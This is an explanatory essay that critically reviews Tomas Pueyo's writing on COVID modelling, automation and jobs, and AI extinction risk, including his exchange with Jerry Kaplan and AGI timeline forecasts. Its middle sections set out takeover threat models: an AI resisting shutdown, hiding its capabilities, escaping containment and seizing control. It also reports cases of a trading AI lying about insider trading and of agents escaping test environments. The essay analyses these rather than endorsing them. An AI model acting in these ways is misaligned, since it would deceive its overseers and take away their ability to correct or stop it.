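# Tomas Pueyo's essays on AI timelines and AI risk

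## From the COVID essays to the first essays on automation, 2020 to March 2023

Tomas Pueyo is a French-Spanish writer and engineer whose newsletter, *Uncharted Territories*, has over 111,000 subscribers. He found a worldwide audience in March 2020 with two long essays on the coronavirus. Since 2023 he has written regularly for general readers about when artificial intelligence will match people, what it will do to their jobs, and whether it could kill everyone.

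Three terms recur in those essays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the tasks a human can do, though Pueyo's definition changes from essay to essay. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Alignment means making an AI's goals match what humans want.

Pueyo has no training in medicine or AI research. In *Enter the Uncharted Territories of the 21st Century*, the post that launched his newsletter, he lists two master's degrees in engineering, from École Centrale Paris and ICAI in Madrid, an MBA from Stanford, and more than a decade of building technology products in Silicon Valley. When COVID arrived, he was vice president of growth at Course Hero, an online learning company. He credited that job with his early alarm, telling Stanford GSB in *Tomás Pueyo, MBA ’10 on His Viral Post* (2020) that people who handle exponential growth every day know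 what it leads to. He launched the newsletter in May 2021 and later left the technology industry to live off it, as he explained in *Episode 247* of the PolicyViz podcast. In the launch post, he already mentions an unfinished book on automation, AI, inequality and politics, and predicts that AI will improve lives beyond recognition while pushing many people into poverty.

### Working backwards from deaths

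Pueyo published *Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now* on the blogging site Medium on 10 March 2020. He based his argument on the gap between known cases and actual cases. In Hubei, the Chinese province around Wuhan, health officials had asked patients when their symptoms began. Doctors diagnosed around 100 people on 21 January, but the symptom dates point to about 1,500 new cases that day. Two days later the authorities closed Wuhan. True cases peaked within days, but the official count kept climbing for 12 more days because patients see a doctor some time after they fall ill.

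Other places had no such record, so Pueyo estimated infections from deaths. He assumed that 1% of infected people die, on average 17.3 days after infection, so one death today implies about 100 infections 17 days ago. If infections double every 6.2 days, they double about 2.8 times in 17.3 days, growing about sevenfold to roughly 700 today. Pueyo rounded the factor up to eight and wrote 800.

The rounding makes little difference, but the inputs matter: a fatality rate of 0.5% would double the answer, and a doubling time of three days would push it above 5,000. The estimate is also unreliable when it rests on only a few deaths. Washington State had 22 deaths and 140 official cases, from which Pueyo estimated about 16,000 true cases. But 19 of the deaths came from a single cluster, and when he counted that cluster as one death, the estimate fell to about 3,000. Trevor Bedford, who worked from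 mutations in the virus instead, estimated about 1,100. The method gave little more than an order of magnitude, but that was enough to show that the official count of 140 was far too low.

Pueyo's most quotable number has weaker support. He wrote that waiting one more day to impose social distancing would produce 40% more cases, and illustrated this with a model whose numbers he called fictitious, chosen to resemble Hubei. A 40% rise per day means cases double about every two days. With the 6.2-day doubling time he used earlier in the essay, a day's delay adds about 12%, which is still a large increase for one day but less than a third of his figure.

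### The hammer and the dance

*Coronavirus: The Hammer and the Dance* followed nine or ten days later and discussed what governments should do. Pueyo roughly estimated how many people would die in the United States if it did nothing. If 75% of people caught the virus and 4% of those died, the toll would be about 10 million. With milder assumptions, he got 500,000. Most of the difference came from the fatality rate, which he tied to whether hospitals could provide intensive care. About 5% of cases need it, and most of those patients die without it.

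His alternative had two phases, which he described using the reproduction number R, the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. The "hammer" is a short, strict lockdown that drives R far below 1. The "dance" is the long period afterwards, until a vaccine or treatment arrives, in which a government holds R just under 1. Pueyo wanted officials to list every available measure, estimate how much each lowers R and how much economic, social and ethical harm it does, and then choose the set that keeps R below 1 with the least harm. Testing, contact tracing and bans on large events would come early on such a list, and school closures would come late. He drew charts of this ranking and labelled them as made up, since nobody had the data.

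Pueyo argued for the hammer as a way to buy time. A few weeks would let countries produce masks and ventilators, set up testing, and learn which measures work. He promised that the lockdown would take "weeks, not months". His evidence was Hubei, where the outbreak was under control in about five weeks, and South Korea, which had managed without ordering people to stay home. Yet Hubei let only one person per household out every three days to buy food, and South Korea had a tracing system that Europe lacked. Pueyo granted that looser enforcement in Italy, France and Spain would probably make the hammer last longer. His forecast that life would be close to normal during the dance fared poorly in Europe. The modelling paper *Three pre-vaccine responses to Covid-like epidemics* dates the continent's second lockdown to around 1 November 2020.

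### Reception and later verdicts

The first essay drew 40 million views in about two weeks, and volunteers translated it into some 30 languages. Pueyo said that several governments acted on the day they received it. On 12 March, Britain's Channel 4 News put him opposite John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government. The Sheffield researcher Warren Pearce recounts in *What does Covid-19 mean for expertise?* that Pueyo put his hands over his face when Edmunds spoke of achieving herd immunity. They disagreed mostly about timing and strategy, since the government's advisers thought it was too early to lock down. Pearce also faulted Pueyo for not publishing his methods and code, which is a little harsh, because the essay links to a spreadsheet with his case estimates.

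Others worried about laypeople becoming public health leaders. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told BuzzFeed News in *I'm Not An Epidemiologist But…* that this was not ideal, but that their posts were persuading people to keep apart when the federal government was not. Pueyo defended himself by citing the need for speed: "You make decisions first and then you correct later."

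Most later judgements support Pueyo's central point that delay kills. By the summer Edmunds himself was saying that Britain had locked down too late, and a New Statesman columnist who had dismissed Pueyo in March wrote that he had been wrong to. In November 2025 the UK's public inquiry concluded that a week's delay had led to 23,000 more deaths in England's first wave, according to BBC News in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The figure is a counterfactual estimate, and there are dissenters. The microbiologist David Livermore (2023), in *The Covid inquiry is pushing pro-lockdown myths*, calls the claim that an earlier lockdown would have saved countless lives demonstrably untrue.

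The inquiry supports early action more clearly than it supports the hammer. It also found that Britain might have avoided lockdown altogether if ministers had brought in voluntary distancing and household isolation before 16 March, and that pandemic measures did children profound and avoidable harm, as the Children's Rights Alliance for England notes in its *Briefing* on the report. Pueyo had left room for such harms in his ranking of measures, but neither he nor the governments that locked down had numbers for them.

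### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Pueyo's AI essays take much the same approach as his COVID essays. He looks for a quantity that doubles at a steady pace and projects it into the future, he wants people to act before the harm shows up in official figures, and he argues with charts. He also returned to the idea of hidden cases in March 2023, when he promised readers an article on why unemployment caused by AI was hard to see in the statistics. That claim had no record behind it like Hubei's symptom dates, which had let anyone check that the hidden COVID cases were real.

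The larger difference is in what produces the curve. An epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person infects several others, and it slows when people keep apart or when the virus runs out of people to infect. Anyone who knows R and the share of the population still susceptible can estimate roughly when growth will slow. Trends in AI are lines fitted to past data on computing power, test scores or the length of tasks that models complete. They may hold for years, and some have, but the fit alone does not explain why growth should continue at that pace or where it should stop. An epidemic forecast can also be checked within weeks, while a forecast of AGI can stay untested for a decade. In a 2020 interview with Eric Ries, Pueyo acknowledged a version of this limit when he discussed why other catastrophes, such as climate change, do not allow the same approach.

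Pueyo told PolicyViz that he goes straight to scientific papers, reads mostly the abstracts, and usually skips the methods section unless a result looks odd. This works well for a generalist when the studies are sound, but it is riskier with AI benchmarks, where the meaning of a trend often depends on how researchers measured it.

### Latent demand and the automation essays

Pueyo started writing about AI and work in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. He began by comparing accountants with farmers. Accountants' share of the population more than doubled in fifty years, even though spreadsheets were expected to ruin them, while most farming jobs vanished as machines made farmers far more productive. In *When Will AI Take Your Job*, Pueyo argues that the difference is latent demand, the extra amount people would buy if a product became cheaper or better.

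When machines take over some tasks, the product becomes cheaper to make, and competition passes the saving on to buyers. Buyers want more, so firms hire people for the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Once buyers have enough, sales no longer keep up with rising productivity, and employment falls. Pueyo took this pattern from the economist James Bessen's *Automation and jobs*, a history of American industry, which shows that employment in textiles and in iron and steel grew for nearly a century before it dropped, and that employment in car making grew until the 1950s. Food reached the turning point early because people can eat only so much, but Pueyo thought accounting had not reached it.

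The number of workers an industry needs equals what it sells divided by what each worker produces. If output per worker triples, employment falls by a third when sales double and rises by a third when they quadruple. In Pueyo's example, a piece of clothing takes ten days of work before automation and three days after. He supposes that the price halves and customers buy four times as many. Four pieces take twelve days of work, where one used to take ten, so employment rises by 20%.

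That result requires purchases to grow far more than proportionally as the price falls. In the example, halving the price has to raise sales 3.3 times just to keep employment level, which economists would call a price elasticity of about 1.7. Wages are only part of most prices, so the required response is larger than it first appears. Pueyo sees this in construction, where land, materials, financing and permits make up most of the cost. Automating the building work would barely lower prices and would probably eliminate jobs.

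He is less careful with lawyers. He supposes that AI does 80% of the work on a case, so that a lawyer can take five times as many, and that fees fall by 60%, and he concludes that employment in law would grow. That would happen only if clients brought more than five times as many cases, and he gives no reason to expect that many. His counter-case is more convincing. If judges' time limits the courts, lawyers cannot take on extra cases however far their fees fall, the best lawyers win the market, and the rest lose their jobs.

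Pueyo expects the average worker to fare worst in films, music and sport, since people already watch and listen for many hours a day. Once recording and broadcasting made copies almost free, audiences everywhere could choose the best performers, and more of the money went to them. Cristiano Ronaldo earned $93 million in 2017, while Pelé's reported pay in 1960 was about $1.1 million in today's money. The top 1% of pop stars took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003. Pueyo's figures for the collapse of live music after the arrival of radio are less reliable. He says in a footnote that ChatGPT gave him the figures for the fall in American vaudeville theatres, from about 1,500 to a few hundred, and that he could not find the passage in the book it cited.

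He concludes from this that "if your job is mostly intellectual and not regulated, it's at risk." This rule leaves out latent demand, though by his own account intellectual work with plenty of unmet demand should gain jobs for a while, as he expects in healthcare. The rule follows from his theory only if productivity rises so fast that it outpaces demand almost everywhere. He does say that automation is arriving extremely fast, within years or at most decades, but he left the argument for that speed to an article for paying subscribers.

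*Automation: Fear of the Past, Economists' Mistakes, and More*, another essay for subscribers, dated 30 March 2023, addresses the optimistic argument that people have automated work for two hundred years and still have jobs. In its free opening, Pueyo says that this time is different, and that even a repeat of the past would be no comfort. The earlier essay gives part of his reasoning. Displaced workers need new jobs, but he expects new companies to hire few people, because the same tools that let one founder start a business alone also do the work of the staff. Past full employment shows that new work appeared each time, but not that the next machines will leave enough of it for people.

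Readers tested the theory in the comments, and Pueyo (2023) answered many of them. One from New Zealand said that live music was growing again. Pueyo guessed that any revival was a fraction of what radio had destroyed and asked for data. When the reader found that nobody in New Zealand collected any, Pueyo joked that perhaps the trend was too small, so the point remains open. Another reader asked whether jobs in fast food and snacks had made up for the lost farm jobs. Pueyo replied that far less than 70% of the population works in food today, so the net loss must be real. He is surely right about the total, but the answer for any one industry depends heavily on where one draws its border.

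Pueyo conceded more to the objection about childcare. In the essay, he had imagined that AI tutors would let parents work from home while their children learned, and that childcare centres would lose customers. A kindergarten worker in Japan replied that staff spend most of the day taking children to the toilet, helping them eat and calming them down. Pueyo agreed that AI would not do those things in the coming years and described it instead as a helper for the staff, a change from his original forecast. A reader with thirty years in semiconductor manufacturing similarly wrote that automation had raised output all that time but had barely affected the work of repairing machines and developing processes. Pueyo replied, "Hopefully most industries are like that."

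## The argument that AI could kill everyone, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Pueyo published *OpenAI and the Biggest Threat in the History of Humanity*, in which he used the dispute to explain to general readers why AI might kill everyone. In March he had worried about jobs, but he now called the risk of extinction from AI the biggest problem humanity had ever faced.

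Pueyo took most of the argument from others. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with its best-known example, a machine that makes paperclips. He calls Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for two decades, the worldwide expert on alignment. Yudkowsky also popularised the word FOOM (a sound, like "zoom", rather than an acronym) for self-improvement so fast that an AI goes from about human level to superintelligence almost at once.

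### The argument in six steps

Pueyo uses "AGI" here to mean a machine that can do nearly anything a human can, including deciding what it wants to do and doing physical work through robots.

1. **An AGI can do AI research.** People improve computer systems, so a machine with all human abilities can work on improving itself. It needs no sleep and can run many copies of itself at once.
2. **It improves itself very fast (FOOM).** Each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Pueyo fears that the climb to superintelligence would take hours, days or weeks, or months "if we're lucky".
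3. **Nobody knows how to align it.** People disagree about what they want, so they cannot tell a machine what to aim for. An AI that can alter itself might also change whatever goal they gave it.
4. **Almost any goal leads it to neutralise humans.** This is instrumental convergence: whatever an agent finally wants, it will do better with more resources and without anyone able to stop it. Bostrom's AI wants as many paperclips as possible, so it is better off without people, who might switch it off and whose bodies contain usable atoms. It also has a reason to hide how capable it has become.
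5. **People cannot contain it.** Pueyo holds that a superintelligence would defeat any confinement that humans could devise.
6. **So alignment has to work the first time.** If people get the first superintelligence wrong, they will not have a second chance.

Pueyo then adds that building one aligned AGI would not be enough. That AGI would have to take over enough of the world to stop anyone else from building a misaligned one.

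### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

Pueyo's definition of AGI implies that an AGI could do AI research, since it can do nearly everything. But the definition includes more than this step requires, because a system could be an excellent researcher without deciding for itself what it wants. The later steps do require a machine with goals. AI has also gained research ability bit by bit. It already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, though it does not yet match people at everything.

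The argument that FOOM would be fast rests on two analogies. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. DeepMind also used AI to find a faster way to multiply matrices, an operation at the heart of most computing. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result. AI research has no equally clear measure of success, and its experiments take time and computing power. Getting better at Go also didn't make AlphaZero better at designing programs like itself. The matrix result is more relevant because faster multiplication can speed up AI itself, but it is a single improvement rather than a series in which each one leads to the next.

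Self-improvement speeds up only if the AI gets better at making discoveries faster than the discoveries get harder. Suppose the first round takes a month. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will fit into two months. If each takes twice as long, because the easy discoveries come first, ten rounds will take 1,023 months, or about 85 years. Pueyo explains why rounds might get shorter but does not consider why they might get longer. He does consider the objection that electricity and computing power would limit an AGI. He answers that a superintelligent AGI could make money on the stock market and build its own solar panels and chips, but this assumes it has already passed those limits.

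Pueyo cited one outside estimate, from users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who expected nearly two years to pass between "weak" AI and superintelligence. He discounted it because weak AI can mean a system that is good at only one narrow task. The objection is fair, but only his analogies support his own estimate of hours or weeks.

His case that alignment is unsolved is better, though he overstates what alignment requires. He says that the AI must want exactly the same thing as humans. Nearly all people would rather not die, even though they disagree about morals, and an AI could respect that preference without settling any other question. The worry that an AI would rewrite its own goals is also hard to reconcile with instrumental convergence. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, since changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips.

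Instrumental convergence is the best-argued step. It requires only an agent that plans ahead and prefers some outcomes to others, not malice or consciousness. But it is a much stronger argument that an AI would resist shutdown than that an AI would kill everyone. The second conclusion also requires that the AI have a goal without limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that killing people be easier than working around them. As evidence that an AI would deceive people, Pueyo cites chatbots' false statements and a simulated trading program that committed insider trading and lied about it. Only the trading program is relevant, because a chatbot that makes a mistake need not be hiding anything. His evidence that an AI could escape containment came from fiction and role-play between people, but the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments have since given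 that worry a firmer basis.

The conclusion that alignment must work the first time depends mostly on how quickly AI reaches superintelligence. If it takes years, researchers can study weaker systems, see how they fail and correct them. That would give people the practice Pueyo says they cannot have, but it would not make AI safe, since a capable system might behave well only while people were watching.

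### The exchange with Jerry Kaplan

In BGR's *The scariest thing I read about OpenAI’s Altman fiasco* (2023), Chris Smith wrote that Pueyo's essay had changed his mind slightly. He was struck by an invented scenario in which an AI inside OpenAI secretly arranges Altman's firing. Pueyo followed the scenario with the words "This is not what happened. Probably."

In a long comment under the essay, Jerry Kaplan said he thought Pueyo was way off base on extinction. Kaplan holds a doctorate in computer science and teaches at Stanford, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Jerry Kaplan*. He also co-founded four startups, two of which went public, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jerry Kaplan*. He called himself a big fan of Pueyo and said that the analysis of automation was "hands down the best I've ever seen" and that he was assigning it to his students.

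Kaplan's main point was that AI is automation, a tool that people use for good or bad ends. He said it would not wake up and develop goals of its own, and he considered it illogical that a system would override its assigned goals unless someone had designed it to. Pueyo replied that brains are automation in the same sense, and that human brains have the same structure as ape brains, only more of it. He asked Kaplan to name the fundamental difference between an organic brain and a synthetic one. He also said that an AGI would pursue the goal people had given it, and that this goal would turn out not to be what they wanted. He was not predicting that it would inexplicably grow new goals. This argument avoids Kaplan's objection and is better than the one in the essay, where Pueyo had warned that the AI might change its goals.

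They also disagreed about self-improvement. Kaplan said that intelligence is not a single unbounded quantity and that gains from self-improvement would level off. Gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20, however quickly they come. Pueyo answered that evolution is slow because it relies on random variation and reproduction, and selects for survival and sex rather than raw intelligence. An artificial brain has none of these constraints. That explains why AI could improve faster than brains did, but Pueyo gave no reason why its gains would not level off.

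In a second comment, Kaplan brought up reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. He called this a finishing school and took it as evidence that AI can be "socialized". Pueyo did not address this directly but repeated that instrumental convergence was the biggest problem, because whatever goal an AI has, people who refuse to lose control will be in its way.

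Pueyo's follow-up essay, *The Singularity Is Fear* (2023), contains evidence that bears on both positions. Pueyo quotes Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Labenz found it "totally amoral", and in one role-play it suggested assassinating leading AI researchers by name. The public version behaved much better. So the training Kaplan praised does change how a model acts, but the model did not behave safely by default, and a chatbot's good behaviour does not establish what a much more capable system would do.

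Kaplan listed engineered viruses, nuclear war and climate change as other dangers, and said that fear of extinction by AI drew attention away from nearer problems such as disinformation and biased algorithms. Pueyo agreed that a virus could kill everyone, but he ranked nuclear war and climate change lower because he thought they would leave survivors who could rebuild. He was ranking dangers by their worst possible outcome, while Kaplan was ranking them by how likely and how well understood they are. Kaplan also thought that building an AI able to wipe out humanity would take a Manhattan Project, and that there would be plenty of warning. In reply, Pueyo suggested that OpenAI, with its 750 talented people, was such a project.

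Kaplan and Pueyo ended closer to agreement than they began. Kaplan granted that the risk was above zero and that programs would probably rival human brains in many ways. Pueyo granted that AGI was not imminent and did not call for the "crazy urgency" of COVID. That is far milder than his essay, which describes the threat as "rushing at us like a train".

### The odds and the burden of proof

In the essay, Pueyo estimates a 70–80% chance that AGI will be good for humanity and a 20–30% chance that it will destroy humanity. In his reply to Kaplan, he put the chance of destruction at 20%. He explained that he had read Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, thought of dozens of counterarguments, and found that they already had a response to each one. He concluded by deduction alone that doom was very likely, and lowered the odds only "inductively, based on previous cases, and through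 hope."

But failing to find a hole in an argument does not make its conclusion likely. Someone who gives each of six claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a 26% chance. At 90% each, the result is 53%, and at 50% it is under 2%. Pueyo made no such calculation. His 20% is a judgement about how far to trust a long argument on a subject where nobody has a track record. When another reader said that inductive arguments made extinction much less likely, Pueyo replied that "you can't use inductive arguments in a singularity". If that is true, he has no basis but hope for his own reduction.

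Pueyo considered even a 1% risk of extinction unacceptable, so the exact figure hardly mattered to his argument. One reader objected that nobody could falsify the argument, asked what observation would count against the paperclip story, and said that being able to imagine a disaster does not make it likely. Pueyo asked whether the reader could confidently defend a probability below 1% over the next ten years. If not, he said, the reader should be "freaking out". He argued that because the consequences were so grave, sceptics had to prove that the disaster could not happen.

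Pueyo makes two different demands. The first, defending a probability below 1%, is hard but possible. The second, proving that something cannot happen, is almost never possible, and anyone could demand it about any imagined catastrophe. Kaplan had made this point using the example of an alien invasion, and Pueyo answered that aliens were much less likely than dangerous AI. He may well be right, but this answer means that he too has to argue for a probability, not just ask the other side to. High stakes are a good reason to act on a small risk, but they are not evidence of how large the risk is.

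The reader pressed him, saying that people who expect AGI soon should have to prove it. Pueyo agreed, and said that people who call AI safe must also prove their claim. This is much more reasonable than his opening position. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test several steps in the argument on weaker systems, including how much AI speeds up AI research and whether models resist shutdown.

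### How much to slow down

Pueyo wrote that he wanted AI to move as fast as possible, but also that waiting a few more years or even decades for AGI would be worth it if the alternative might be extinction. These views are consistent if delay lowers the risk enough. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AGI would end all death, a year's delay would lead to at most about that many preventable deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. A year's delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk by about three-quarters of a point, and ten years' delay would have to lower it by about 7.5 points from Pueyo's 20 to 30 percent. Counting future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger.

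It is hard to make delay reduce the risk, because researchers would have to use the time to make progress on alignment and rival developers would have to slow down too. One reader doubted that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea would. Pueyo replied that he did not want to slow down by much. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's chief executive for three days after the firing, had suggested in September 2023 slowing from a speed of 10 to 1 or 2. Pueyo preferred 8, with much more investment in alignment and a further slowdown if AGI seemed to be approaching. At that speed, ten years of progress would take twelve and a half years, compared with 50 to 100 at Shear's. Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence could destroy humanity within our lifetimes, goes further than either. He told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the United States, China and other countries should stop it together.

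Pueyo's proposal fits poorly with his own argument. Slowing down when AGI seems close works only if people can see it coming, but he had warned that an AI would hide its abilities and might reach superintelligence within hours. He told another reader that since nobody knows when FOOM will happen, people must be cautious early. Going from 10 to 8 makes sense for someone who expects AI to improve more slowly and with visible warnings, which is closer to Kaplan's view.

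### Why the board fired Altman

Pueyo thought Altman's firing showed how serious the danger was. Four of the six directors had to vote for it, and neither Altman nor his colleague Greg Brockman had, so the other four must have. They included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who cared deeply about alignment, and Helen Toner, who had made a career in AI safety. The founders had also set up the board so that directors with no financial stake could remove a chief executive who did not put safety first. Pueyo concluded that the decision was probably linked to alignment, though he called this a guess. Some of his evidence was weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that employees had left "several months ago" to found the rival company Anthropic because they thought OpenAI neglected alignment, but a reader pointed out that Anthropic dated from 2021.

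By 23 November, with Altman back in charge, the guess had become a finding. "This drama is about AI safety", Pueyo wrote in the follow-up. He cited a Reuters report that researchers had written to the board about a possible breakthrough called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters' sources had described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances. He also cited Labenz, who had warned a director about GPT-4 and learned that the director had never tried it. Labenz himself did not think that his warning had caused the firing, as he wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*

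The outside review of March 2024 contradicted Pueyo. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the previous board fired Altman because he and the directors had lost trust in each other, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". Pueyo had promised to read the full report, but Tech Brew noted that the investigation never produced a written one. Outsiders therefore have only the summary from OpenAI, which has an interest in reassuring them.

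Former directors gave their accounts under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Altman rejected that description. The jury sided with him and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

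This testimony fits the review's finding about trust, but it also shows why trust and safety are hard to separate. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board doubted what Altman was telling it when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed review by the company's safety board, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

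Sutskever's views come closest to the motive that Pueyo imagined. Before the firing, he told fellow directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Karen Hao's reporting in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Earlier in 2023, he had told his team that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, as Fortune (2025) recounted from Hao's book *Empire of AI*. So Pueyo was right that safety played a part and that at least one director was thinking about AGI. But he went too far in linking the firing to a fear that OpenAI was approaching AGI and was not prepared to contain it. In the reported testimony, the directors say they could not believe what Altman told them, and none of them mentions Q*.

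## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, 2024 to January 2026

Pueyo's warning of November 2023 was urgent only if AGI was near, and he relied on other people's forecasts for the date. His main source was Metaculus, which he calls a prediction market, although its users do not stake money. Over the next two years his dates moved closer, but his definition of AGI also changed.

| Written | Date for AGI | What AGI meant | Source of the date |
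|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 9–17 years away (2032–2040) | A machine that can do nearly anything a human can, including physical work | Metaculus |
| Mid-2024 | 2032 | AI that can do what most humans can do | "The market" |
| January 2025 | 1–5 years away (2026–2030) | AI more intelligent than humans | Forecasters and heads of AI companies |
| November 2025 | End of 2027 for "weak" AGI, 2033 for a stricter version | Metaculus's own tests; Pueyo himself meant nearly all virtual tasks, and then AI research | Metaculus |

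The last change of definition matters most. Pueyo (2025), in *When Will We Make God?*, first describes AGI as AI that does nearly all virtual tasks better than nearly any human. This definition excludes much of a janitor's work, which involves hundreds of very different tasks, many of them physical. He then proposes a more practical test, an AI good enough to replace AI researchers, because such a system could speed up the automation of everything else. This is a sensible milestone to watch for, but it is much easier to reach than the one he set in 2023, so a forecast date can move closer even if the technology has not advanced.

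The forecasts he cited did not move in one direction either. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives Metaculus's medians for October 2022 as 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. In *How Fast Will AI Automation Arrive?*, Pueyo (2023) put the markets' date about 15 years away. By January 2025 he was reporting forecasts of weak AGI by the end of 2026 and full AGI in about 2031. Ten months later, those dates had slipped to the end of 2027 and 2033, respectively. He did not remark on the change, though he was telling readers that AGI was getting close.

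To count as weak AGI on Metaculus, a single system must pass a particular Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on school-level mathematics and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. An AI could do all of that and still be unable to hold down a job. Pueyo says in a footnote that this definition is easier to meet than his own. Metaculus's stricter definition includes robotics, which he thinks is the main reason its forecast date is later.

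He also pointed to the mode of each forecast, the most likely date, which was September 2026 for weak AGI and April 2029 for the stricter version. The median, with half the probability on either side, is a better summary when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Someone preparing for a catastrophe might prefer a date even earlier than the mode. *AI risk timelines 10% chance by year X should be the headline* recommends the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. That date would suit Pueyo better than the mode does, because he considers even a 1% risk of extinction unacceptable.

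### From exam scores to jobs

In *The Most Important Time in History Is Now*, published on 29 January 2025, Pueyo reacted to two new models, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. He relied mostly on test results. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, o3 scored 88%, against about 81% for people with doctorates in the relevant field. On FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, it scored 25%, where no earlier model had passed 2%. Pueyo compared the best AI of four years earlier to a rat, and successive models to a dog, a high school student, an undergraduate and finally a PhD. He told readers to project that progress into the future.

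Pueyo concluded that AI could program AI better than most humans because OpenAI's model ranked 175th among competitive programmers. But a programming contest specifies exactly what the program must do, much as an exam sets complete questions with known answers. Most jobs are less clearly defined, and someone building an AI system has to decide what is worth trying and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Pueyo had accepted this by November, when he wrote that language models could answer questions better than most people but could not yet do a job.

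He was also too quick to dismiss a fundamental limit. He quoted Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind, who said that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can provably solve any problem if allowed to generate enough intermediate steps. Such a proof shows that some transformer could compute the answer, but not that training will find that transformer or that the number of steps will be practical.

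DeepSeek impressed Pueyo most. R1 cost users 25 times less than o1, OpenAI's previous model, and he called it the first AI that felt like a capable research collaborator. He concluded that DeepSeek had proved that models could use "orders of magnitude" less money, energy and compute, though he said in a footnote that DeepSeek might be hiding how much compute it used. A factor of 25 is only a little over one order of magnitude, and it compares prices, which may differ from what the company spends. His account of how R1 learned is more useful. A model can be trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, so it needs less human writing to learn from. This works well in mathematics and programming, but less well where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. He left discussion of the remaining obstacles to *The Steps to AGI* (2025), an essay for subscribers.

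BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, included a recording of Pueyo's January essay in the audio feed for those courses.

### What the scaling chart shows

Pueyo's argument of November 2025 is more careful. He says that models improve predictably as developers add resources, and that they complete longer and longer tasks. He argues that they will soon be able to do the work of AI researchers, and that automated research will lead quickly to superintelligence. The last step is the FOOM argument from 2023.

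Pueyo begins with a chart from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It plots test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, against compute, data and model size. He says predictions get "linearly better" with each additional order of magnitude. This misreads the chart. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that loss falls by a roughly constant proportion, not a constant amount, with each tenfold increase.

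In Kaplan's fit, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A loss of 4 would fall to 3.57, then 3.18, then 2.83. The trend is remarkably regular, as Pueyo says, but each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

The models' abilities may still improve quickly, because a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. But nobody has a formula that converts loss into the ability to do a researcher's job, so the chart cannot show when AGI will arrive. Nor does it establish Pueyo's conclusion that models will "eventually get there" with more resources. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relies on a looser version of the same regularity in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). He says that performance keeps growing "somewhat predictably" with compute and data, and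 that the money already committed to data centres guarantees some further progress.

### Longer tasks and small mistakes

The growing length of the tasks AI can complete is better evidence about jobs. Researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time, and it has doubled every few months. Some of Pueyo's readers told him that a 50% success rate was useless and that they would pay attention at 99%. He replied that progress at 50%, 80% or 90% is "basically the same", because long tasks fail when small mistakes accumulate.

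Pueyo's claim that horizons at different success rates double together holds in a simple model. Suppose an AI gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing *n* steps is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 99% for one step, about 80% for 22 steps and about 50% for 69. Halving the error rate doubles all three horizons, to about 2, 44 and 138 steps.

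But the readers' objection also had merit. The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it takes about six more doublings to reach the same length. The evaluation group METR found a doubling time of seven months in its 2025 study of time horizons. At that pace, the delay is about three and a half years, which is a large part of the forecast for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

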